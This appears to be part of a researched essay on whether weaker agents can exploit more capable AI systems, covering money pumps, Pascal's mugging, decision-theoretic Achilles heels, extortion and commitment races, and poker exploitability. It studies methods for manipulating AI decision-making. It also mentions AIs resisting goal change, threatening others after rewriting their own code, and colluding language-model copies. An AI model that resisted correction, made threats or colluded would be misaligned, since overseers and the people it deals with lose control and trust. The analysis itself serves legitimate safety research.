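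Bales still allows a weaker claim, that training and competition should push AI systems towards behaving like agents that nobody can exploit, especially in situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Since AI systems will work among people, that might include immunity to the schemes that people are capable of carrying out. This would make it harder for a weaker agent to use an obvious money pump repeatedly. There is much less reason to expect the same protection in unusual situations, which an exploiter can seek out, because current training methods improve a system's behaviour mainly in situations like those it meets in training.

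### Agents that decline to compare

Gustafsson does offer a money pump for the completeness axiom, but other philosophers think an agent could escape it without changing its preferences. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), imagines an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, but it still has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

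A trader could offer to swap the agent's egg for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may make both and lose a dollar. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading away the egg, the agent would therefore refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

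If the agent knows which choices are coming, following this policy never forces it to act against its preferences. Suppose it has turned down A and now faces a choice between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. If C were worse than B, the agent would have a reason to break the policy. But then both B and C would be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

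Gustafsson objected in the comments that once the egg is gone, its earlier availability is no reason to refuse anything. Thornley replied that his claim is about how advanced AI systems might behave, and that they might follow the policy whether or not rationality requires it. That reply is enough for the narrower question of exploitation, because a trader can't take money from an agent that refuses the trade, even if its reasons for refusing are weak.

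The AI researcher John Wentworth had a more practical objection. In the comments on *Why not subagents*, he and Thornley discuss an agent that has a mushroom pizza and would prefer pepperoni, but can't compare either with anchovy. The only way to get pepperoni is to trade for anchovy first, so an agent that trades only for things it prefers will never get it. Thornley answered that an agent that knows both trades are coming can make the first in order to make the second. Wentworth pointed out that real agents rarely know which trades will come. Thornley thinks they can use probabilities instead. If there is a 50% chance of a later swap to pepperoni, accepting the anchovy is like accepting a lottery with equal chances of anchovy and pepperoni.

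*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports Thornley's view with proofs. It gives a rule under which agents with incomplete preferences never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. One worry is that such an agent slowly fills in the gaps in its preferences, because each choice limits what it will accept later. Petersen proves that this process is still limited when the agent hasn't foreseen all its later choices, and that some sets of options stay incomparable however many choices it makes.

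Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember past offers. If the agent is an AI system that starts each conversation afresh, a trader could make the first swap in one conversation and the second in another. The agent would then have no record of having turned down the egg, and could lose the dollar.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes this work to show that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Some researchers propose building agents that don't. Thornley hopes that preferential gaps could help make an AI willing to let people shut it down, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends violating both the completeness and continuity axioms. A very capable AI might therefore be designed to violate the axioms without becoming exploitable by weaker agents.

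### Pascal's mugging

An agent can also satisfy all four axioms and still hand over its money for almost nothing. In a short dialogue from 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The promise is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, more than the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

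Being more sceptical doesn't help by itself. If Pascal made his probability a thousand times smaller, the mugger could just as easily make the promise a million times larger. Pascal is safe if his probability shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows, or if there is a limit to how much he values anything. For example, if no outcome could be worth more than a million happy days to him, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any outcome would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day.

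Doubting that the other party can pay is sometimes enough to protect an agent from a bad bet. In the St. Petersburg game, the prize starts at $2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, and the player collects it at the first tails. The chance of winning $2 is 1/2, the chance of winning $4 is 1/4, and so on, so each possible prize adds $1 to the average. The number of possible prizes is infinite, so an agent that values every dollar equally would pay any finite price to play. But if the seller can pay out no more than about $1 billion, the game is worth only about $31. Pascal's mugger gets around this check by claiming supernatural powers.

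Bales describes a related weakness in agents that violate continuity, which he calls quasi-exploitability. An agent that won't accept any risk of some terrible outcome will pay a penny to remove a risk of it, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. Gustafsson considers this arbitrarily close to pure exploitation, since the seller gets a fixed payment for giving up almost nothing. A seller who could find or invent a million such risks could collect $10,000.

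Bales is not convinced that a capable agent would want to be immune. An AI that cared about suffering in proportion to the number of people affected might regard infinitely many people suffering as infinitely bad. It would then be reasonable, by the AI's own standards, to pay a small fixed amount to reduce the chance of that, however slightly. He also does not think such an agent would be easy to exploit. If a stranger offers it infinite value for £100, it should ask whether another use of the £100 is more likely to produce infinite value. The stranger is probably lying, and spending the money on scientific research, for example, might have a much better chance.

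This reply protects the agent's money from crude muggers only while better long shots are available, and it does not stop the agent from spending everything on remote possibilities. A weaker agent might still profit by making its own project look like the best long shot available. To do so, it would need to deceive the stronger agent about evidence, which is much harder than naming a large number.

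### The Achilles heel hypothesis

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, suggests that more of these faults could persist in very capable systems. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) defines an Achilles heel as a lasting delusion about how to make decisions, which designers or training could introduce. It causes failures in special situations but does little or no harm in ordinary ones. He hypothesizes that even a superintelligence could have one, and supports this with puzzles from decision theory, not experiments on AI systems.

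One puzzle involves causal decision theory, which judges each option by what it would cause. An agent can choose one of two boxes or decline to play. A predictor with a copy of the agent's program has already worked out which box the agent will choose, and has put a $1 charge in that box and $3 in the other.

Let p be the probability the agent gives to the charge being in the first box. By its reasoning, the first box is worth 3 − 4p dollars on average and the second is worth 4p − 1. These add up to 2, so whatever p is, at least one box seems to be worth $1 or more. The agent therefore plays every round expecting to gain at least $1 and loses $1 each time, which adds up to a $100 loss after 100 rounds.

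The predictor need not be cleverer than the agent, because it can run the copy and see what the copy does. But the agent has easy ways to avoid losing money. If it could choose by a coin toss that the copy couldn't reproduce, it would gain $1 a round on average. It could also learn from its losses. The learning agents that Oesterheld and colleagues designed would eventually decline to play in nearly every round, because declining guarantees them a payoff of zero.

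The other puzzle is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3.

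A bookmaker can take money from a halfer who follows causal decision theory. On Sunday, he offers Beauty a bet that loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails, which is worth $1.50 to her on average. Each time she wakes, he offers another bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. At even odds, this seems to be worth $1, so she accepts. But if the coin lands tails, she accepts it twice:

| | Sunday's bet | Bets on waking | Total |
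|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$13 | +$11 | −$2 |
| Tails | +$16 | −$9 − $9 | −$2 |

She loses $2 either way. A thirder would refuse the second bet, because at her odds it loses about $2.33 on average. A halfer who followed evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it would indicate, would also avoid the sure loss, since accepting once indicates that she would accept on the other day too. But Casper describes a variant with coloured rooms in which an agent following this theory is certain to lose $2.

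People don't normally lose their memories between bets, but a computer program can. Anyone who controls when a program starts and what it remembers could put it in Beauty's position, though the puzzle arises only if the program knows this might happen.

### What would keep a delusion in place

Casper expects most of these faults to be unstable in a system that can build successors or learn about its own weaknesses. An agent that follows causal decision theory would see, before the predictor read its program, that a different way of choosing would earn it more, and it would rewrite itself if it could. If an unusual training process caused a fault, a successor trained differently might not have it. Casper adds that an AI could overcome some of its faults just by reading about decision theory, including his paper.

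A commenter on *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper's summary of the paper, also objects that an AI that could get stuck on such puzzles would probably get stuck without anyone's help, and worries more about AIs that wouldn't get stuck. Under Casper's definition, an Achilles heel rarely causes trouble in ordinary situations, which partly answers this objection. An AI could become very capable without ever encountering the situation that triggers its Achilles heel, just as a Go program can reach superhuman strength without encountering the positions it misjudges.

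A fault is more likely to last if the agent can't change itself, or if finding the fault would take more effort than it's worth. It may also last if the agent doesn't regard it as a fault. Philosophers still disagree about Sleeping Beauty, and an AI trained on examples that reward the halfer's answer might go on defending it. Even without settling that dispute, the AI could add up the bets, see that it would lose $2 either way, and refuse the second one. A sure loss is therefore one of the easier faults for a capable agent to catch, as long as it can see all the trades together.

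Faults that come from an agent's goals may last longer. Omohundro argues that AI systems will usually protect their goals from change, because an AI with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. An AI that places no limit on how good an outcome can be may think it is right to pay Pascal's mugger, and so have no reason to change itself so that it would refuse.

Bales makes a similar point about circular preferences. Suppose the pizza agent designs a successor without the circle by making it prefer onion to mushroom. The successor will sometimes pay to swap mushroom for onion, which the original agent considers a change for the worse because it prefers mushroom. The original agent may do better to keep its preferences and refuse to deal with anyone who offers it that series of swaps.

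## How a weaker agent can gain by committing first

An agent can predict perfectly, have consistent preferences, and still lose out to a weaker opponent who makes an irreversible choice first. Once the stronger agent sees that choice, its best reply may be to give way. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his later note on the book, quotes its central claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

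### The game of Chicken

Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Swerving alone is slightly humiliating, and crashing is a disaster. In this table, the weaker driver's payoff comes first:

| | Stronger driver swerves | Stronger driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Weaker driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If neither can commit, then in one equilibrium each goes straight 10% of the time and loses 0.1 on average.

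Suppose the weaker driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view. The stronger driver correctly predicts that the other car will go straight. The stronger driver would lose 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight, so it swerves, and the weaker driver gets 1. The stronger driver has made no mistake, so extra intelligence wouldn't lead to a better choice at that point.

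In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes pedestrians on busy streets who stop trucks by walking in front of them against the lights, so the weaker side wins. He adds that being fully rational and in control of oneself, or having a reputation for it, is not always an advantage.

The weaker agent's commitment has to be real, and the stronger agent has to learn of it before making one of its own. A stronger agent may be better at spotting a fake commitment, such as when a driver in a game of chicken throws out a spare steering wheel. There must also be some outcome that both sides want to avoid. A two-player zero-sum game has no such outcome, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game whatever the opponent commits to. Committing first therefore gains nothing against perfect play in Go, but it can gain a lot in bargaining or war.

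### When better prediction makes an agent worse off

Throwing away the steering wheel would be very risky for the weaker driver if the stronger driver might not notice. An agent known to predict well removes that risk for its opponent.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, between a person and an AI that can simulate the person completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person reasons that the AI will foresee whatever they write, so they write 9. The AI foresees the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

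The person gets $9 and the AI gets $1. Against an AI that couldn't predict them and usually wrote 5, the person would have got nothing by writing 9, and writing 5 would have been better. The person only needed to know that the AI was a good predictor and would respond to its prediction, and didn't need to simulate it.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher found a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a predictor offers an agent a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise, so an agent does better if the predictor expects it to take one box.

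Drescher's version, which *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* sets out, gives the agent more computing power than the predictor. It is known as Agent Simulates Predictor, and it goes like this:

1. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it knows how the agent makes decisions and that the agent can simulate it.
2. The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the opaque box is full.
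3. The agent now treats the contents as fixed. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more either way, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can work out steps 2 and 3 by general reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000, but it would have got $1,000,000 if it were predictably going to take one box without running the simulation. The predictor isn't exploiting the agent, because it doesn't profit from this, but the weaker player in the number game uses the same weakness to make money.

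Extra computing power doesn't always hurt the agent in this way. In a formal model of the problem, also by Slepnev, the agent and the predictor each search for mathematical proofs about what the other will do. When the agent can search for longer but the predictor has stronger axioms, the agent ends up with $1,000. When the predictor can search for longer but the agent has stronger axioms, the agent can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, so it takes one box and gets $1 million. A commenter points out that in the first case, the agent can't rule out that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, so taking both boxes is arguably the right choice.

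### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An agent can also commit to a rule for responding to the other player, and a very simple rule can be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. But players who meet many times can reward and punish each other, which makes lasting cooperation possible.

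Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed ratio between the two players' gains. Here a gain is a player's average score minus the 1 point that each gets when both defect. They call the ratio the extortion factor. In their example it is 3, and the extortioner needs to remember only the last round:

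| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Opponent's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × opponent's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

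The last column shows the change from the extortioner's last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, to its chance of cooperating next. After both cooperate, for example, the value falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column.

Over many rounds these changes average out to zero, because the extortioner's cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The fourth column must then average out to zero as well, so the extortioner gains three times as much as the opponent, however the opponent chooses its moves. Press and Dyson proved this by making a determinant equal zero, so game theorists call these zero-determinant strategies.

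The scores are easy to check for an opponent who always cooperates. If f is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, then

f = (11/13)f + (7/26)(1 − f)

which gives f = 7/11. The extortioner averages (7/11) × 3 + (4/11) × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent averages (7/11) × 3 = 21/11, or about 1.91. These are the scores that Press and Dyson report. The gains are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3.

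An opponent who cooperates at random half the time averages about 1.52 points per round, and the extortioner gets 2.56. If the opponent never cooperates, both soon settle at 1. So the opponent does best by cooperating every time, even though it then gets much less than the 3 points each player would get from mutual cooperation.

A longer memory doesn't help against an extortioner. Press and Dyson proved that any strategy with a longer memory than the extortioner's gets the same scores against it as some strategy that remembers only as much as the extortioner does. A much cleverer opponent could use its memory to work out the extortioner's strategy, but its best reply would still be to cooperate fully. The proof assumes that the same game goes on indefinitely and that the extortioner doesn't change its strategy.

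As the extortion factor rises, the extortioner's best score approaches a limit of 4.33 and the opponent's falls towards 1, which leaves the opponent almost no reason to cooperate. Other strategies of this type can hold the opponent's average score at any chosen level from 1 to 3, but none lets a player fix its own score.

The opponent has more power if the extortioner might change its strategy, because the opponent can then defect until it gets better terms. This makes the contest an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. If the opponent doesn't reason this way, Press and Dyson advise the extortioner to start the strategy and leave it running unattended. Once the extortioner has left, the opponent can't get better terms by defecting.

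### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four simple programs, without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a computer. In each round, both players got €0.30 if they both cooperated and €0.10 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got €0.50 and the other player got nothing.

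Two of the programs were extortionate. The stronger one enforced a ratio of 3, as in Press and Dyson's example, but used different probabilities. The other two programs were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but let the student earn at least as much as they did.

The extortioners beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged €0.192 a round and the mild one €0.208, while the mildly and strongly generous programs averaged €0.235 and €0.237. Students facing the strong extortioner earned about €0.128 a round, and those facing the strongly generous program earned about €0.280.

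If its opponents had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have averaged about €0.373. But students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, while only one of the 30 facing generous programs never did.

When a student cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner, the student lost about €0.011 a round and the extortioner lost about €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this holding out as costly punishment, and more than half of the students reported that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Some may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating earned them more, although students facing the generous programs learned faster with similar financial incentives.

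*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a later experiment that used longer games and told people they were playing a computer. Once people had learned how the program behaved, they cooperated about as much with the extortionate program as with the generous one, and extortion earned more. More than half of the extortioners ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. People gave in more when they knew that no person was taking advantage of them and had time to learn which choices earned the most. A very capable agent that cared only about its own score would presumably give in faster.

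Extortion between people is harder to sustain. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts just destroyed cooperation.

A stronger agent can use extortion too, and may be in a better position to do so. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players with more power over their partners averaged 27.1 cents if they used extortion and 22.1 cents if they didn't. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents with extortion and 22.1 cents without it.

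Extortioners do badly when they meet each other. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a discussion on the website Edge, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that if each player insists on gaining twice as much as the other, neither can gain anything. If extortion spreads through a population because it succeeds, extortioners will meet each other more often.

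*Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) discusses a computer tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran with about 20 strategies. An extortioner with a factor of 2 came second in matches won but second to last in total points. A program that always defected won the most matches and scored the fewest points. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, never finishes a match ahead of its opponent, but it scores well by cooperating with other cooperative strategies.

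These results count against extortion as a general strategy, but less so when there is only one victim. As Shulman notes, extortion works best against one fixed opponent, and a weaker agent trying to get money from one powerful AI may never meet another extortioner. Tit for tat resists the extortioner with a factor of 3, and the two end up in mutual defection at 1 point each. Tit for tat gets 0.91 less than it could by always cooperating, while the extortioner loses 2.73, three times as much. But only an extortioner that can change its strategy will respond to this loss.

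### Refusing threats as a policy

A stronger agent might do better by deciding in advance never to give in. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a rich AI that trades shares and a researcher who has a copy of its code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million unless the AI paid $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI seems nearly certain to pay.

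If the AI follows causal decision theory, it considers the virus only after the release. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI were certain to refuse, the researcher would never release the virus, and the AI would lose nothing.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent compares complete policies before taking its observations into account. Here the AI would compare "pay if threatened", which loses $100 million, with "refuse if threatened", which loses nothing. It would choose to refuse, and would stick to this even if it then saw that the researcher had released the virus.

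The same approach also protects an agent against a subtler scheme. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million, and the researcher knows whether it has happened. The researcher asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. An AI following evidential decision theory pays, because among agents that receive the request, those that pay never have a scandal. But paying doesn't prevent the scandal. A policy of paying costs the AI $100.2 million on average, while a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million.

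When refusing to pay fails to deter a threat, the AI loses more than if it had paid. If the researcher wrongly expects the AI to pay, and releases the virus when it refuses, the AI loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Suppose the researcher always threatens an AI that would pay, and has a probability q of mistakenly threatening one that would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of 150q million dollars, so it is better than paying if q is below two-thirds. But some people would go ahead with a threat whatever they expected the AI to do, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel without looking at the other car, and refusing to pay them only increases the loss.

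Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent following causal decision theory would only partly adopt the right policy for itself. It would change its code to resist future threats from anyone who had not yet copied it. But if the researcher already has the original code, the agent assumes that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher predicts from that copy. It therefore expects the change to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million if the threat comes. If it was sure that the copy would pay, it would spend up to $49 million to avoid the change. An AI could then become far more capable and remain open to threats from anyone who had kept an early version.

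Updateless decision theory avoids this by treating the agent and the copy as running the same algorithm, so deciding to refuse settles what both do. But nobody has worked out in general what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it doesn't give. One version of the theory searches for proofs that a policy leads to a given outcome, which would require unlimited computation. Even that version writes down 1 in the number game, because it can prove that the person has written 9. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and leave the problem open.

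### Commitment races

If committing early is so useful, every agent has a reason to do it before the others. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could end badly for everyone. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about:

1. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, unless it is worried enough about its reputation.
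2. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating.
3. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.
4. Committing earlier means committing with less thought, so agents may bind themselves to policies that clash.

Who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. A weak agent that has barely thought about its opponent may therefore come first, as the person did in the number game, even if the strong agent has already predicted everything the weak one will do.

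Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. Suppose they are dividing $100, and the second can't use more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, or $66.67 for the first and $33.33 for the second. If the first insists on $66.67 and the second on $50, their demands add up to $116.67, and each regards the other as a bully. Updateless agents can have the same problem, because adopting an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once.

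One objection is that a capable agent would foresee the disaster and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pressures it to commit before it is wise enough to do that. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats. He answers that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI could commit by rewriting its code, and it might have less to fear from retaliation. That would make commitment races between AI systems more dangerous. It would also put people at a disadvantage against an AI unless they could bind themselves just as convincingly, perhaps by setting up a machine to act for them.

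Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent agents would very likely avoid commitment races. Kokotajlo is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, though he is not certain that races will be a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposal might keep a small conflict between two sets of demands from becoming a disaster, but no longer thinks it makes the race easy to avoid.

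## How exploitable strong players are in games where it can be measured

An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game provides a guarantee that no opponent can overcome through early commitment, greater skill or more computing power, so these games are the best case for the stronger agent. In some games, researchers can also measure how far a program falls short of equilibrium play. Their results range from a poker program that nobody could reliably beat in a lifetime of play to leading programs that would have lost less by folding every hand.

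### Where the guarantee stops

*Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains when a player should want this guarantee. Suppose Alice expects Bob to predict her strategy and respond as well as he can. She can't expect more than the value of the game, because Bob can hold her to that by playing his own equilibrium strategy. Her equilibrium strategy gets her at least that much, so no other strategy is better. The post notes that this argument fails when there are more than two players or the game isn't zero-sum.

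A simple three-player game shows why. Each player shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two gives each of them a point. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, because when two players do, either choice averages zero points for the third. But if the other two always match each other, which they can do without any skill by always showing heads, a player who chooses at random is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round.

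*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Solly, a program trained to play a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly won 55% of 1,000 two-player hands against o3, a language model from OpenAI. Against two copies of o3, it lost about 3 points per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. The copies hardly bluffed, so their bids revealed their hands, and the copy that played just before Solly profited from what the other revealed. Dewey and colleagues call this a subtle form of collusion. The test was preliminary and Solly's loss was small, but it shows how two weaker players can change a stronger player's results without planning to.

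Playing an equilibrium strategy also protects a player much less when the players share an interest. In Chicken, a driver who swerves because the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel is playing an equilibrium strategy and still loses. The game has another equilibrium in which the other driver swerves. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, neither swerves and they crash.

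### A poker game that is essentially solved

The strongest evidence for the guarantee comes from heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones. A player can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise it. The "big blind" is a forced bet that also serves as the unit for measuring winnings. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced a near-equilibrium strategy for this game in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Their program, Cepheus, plays this strategy.

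They found it with a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program plays against itself and records how much better each other move would have scored. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the program plays rock against paper, it scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so it records a regret of 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Next time, it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. It keeps adding up the regrets and chooses each move with probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals.

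In poker, the program does this separately at every decision point. A decision point is a set of situations that the player can't tell apart because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. The program weights each regret as if it had been trying to reach that point, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. The sum of these separate regrets sets a limit on the regret for the whole strategy, so the program never has to compare complete strategies. A toy poker game with only 288 decision points has more than 10^86 complete strategies.

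A player's regret is how much more they could have averaged per hand by using the best single fixed strategy throughout. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's regret exceeds ε, the exploitabilities of their two average strategies add up to at most 2ε, so the strategies approach equilibrium as the regrets shrink towards zero.

In the extended 2017 version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling and colleagues describe a variant of the algorithm that resets negative totals to zero, so a move that has done badly gets another chance as soon as it proves useful. They ran it on 200 computers for 68.5 days, making 1,579 passes through a game with about 14 trillion distinct decision points. They then calculated the resulting strategy's exploitability directly and found that a perfect opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand against it.

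To judge whether that matters, they imagined someone playing the best response to Cepheus without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. On average this player would finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but with a standard deviation of about 39,000, there would still be roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind. Nobody could therefore distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player at the usual 95% confidence level from a lifetime of results. For this reason, Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved.

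People have done much worse than this imaginary opponent. Visitors to a public website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. To separate skill from luck, Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 most active usernames on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb a hand, more than the roughly 50 mbb a hand that professionals often aim to win from a weaker player.

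### Good results can hide large flaws

Cepheus also gave Bowling and colleagues a way to test earlier programs. This table compares what some of them lose to Cepheus with what they would lose to a best response, in mbb per hand:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 27.4 | 298.1 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
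| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

An almost perfect player wins little from these programs because it plays a balanced strategy instead of targeting their flaws. It gains only from mistakes that happen to lose against that strategy. An opponent built to exploit the programs' flaws would win between 4 and 23 times as much.

Exploitability mostly fell as the programs improved, which supports the view that capability removes exploits. The exception is Hyperborean 2009, which lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did but was much more exploitable. Its developers solved the game in separate pieces, which let them model it in finer detail but gave no guarantee that the combined strategy was sound.

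A large flaw can also go unexploited. Polaris narrowly beat professional poker players in 2008, even though a best response could have won 235 mbb a hand from it, nearly five times what professionals hope to win from a weaker player. To exploit the flaw, the professionals would have had to find that strategy during the match.

### Champions that would have done better to fold

In no-limit poker, players can bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160. In 2016, the leading programs solved a simplified game instead. They grouped similar hands, considered only a few bet sizes, and translated the real game into the simplified one as they played. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested four such programs with a simple exploiter called local best response.

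The exploiter can look up how a bot would act with each of the 1,326 possible private hands. If the bot would raise 90% of the time with a pair of aces and 10% of the time with a pair of twos, a raise multiplies the odds of aces over twos by nine. The exploiter uses the updated probabilities of the hands to estimate the value of each bet it could make. It looks only one action ahead and assumes that if the bot doesn't fold immediately, nobody will bet again. In its most successful tests, it always checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

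It won heavily anyway. These are its winnings in mbb per hand:

| Bot | Exploiter's best result | Exploiter allowed only to fold or call |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 | 1,048 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 | 721 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 522 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 | 407 |

A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb a hand, because the forced bet is a full big blind half the time and half a big blind the rest. Every bot therefore lost more than four times as much to the exploiter as it would have lost by folding every hand. When the top three programs in the 2016 competition played each other, they finished within 24 mbb a hand. Slumbot came second and Act1 third. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

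Most of the losses came from grouping hands together, since the exploiter won thousands of mbb a hand even with bet sizes the bots had planned for. Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that distinguished every hand but, as a tradeoff, planned for only four actions. It lost 2,403 mbb a hand when the exploiter could choose from many more bet sizes.

The exploiter's reasoning was crude, but it had complete access to the bot's strategy, which a weaker player at the table would not have. The results therefore suggest a risk mainly from opponents who can obtain a copy of a program or play it often enough to learn how it behaves.

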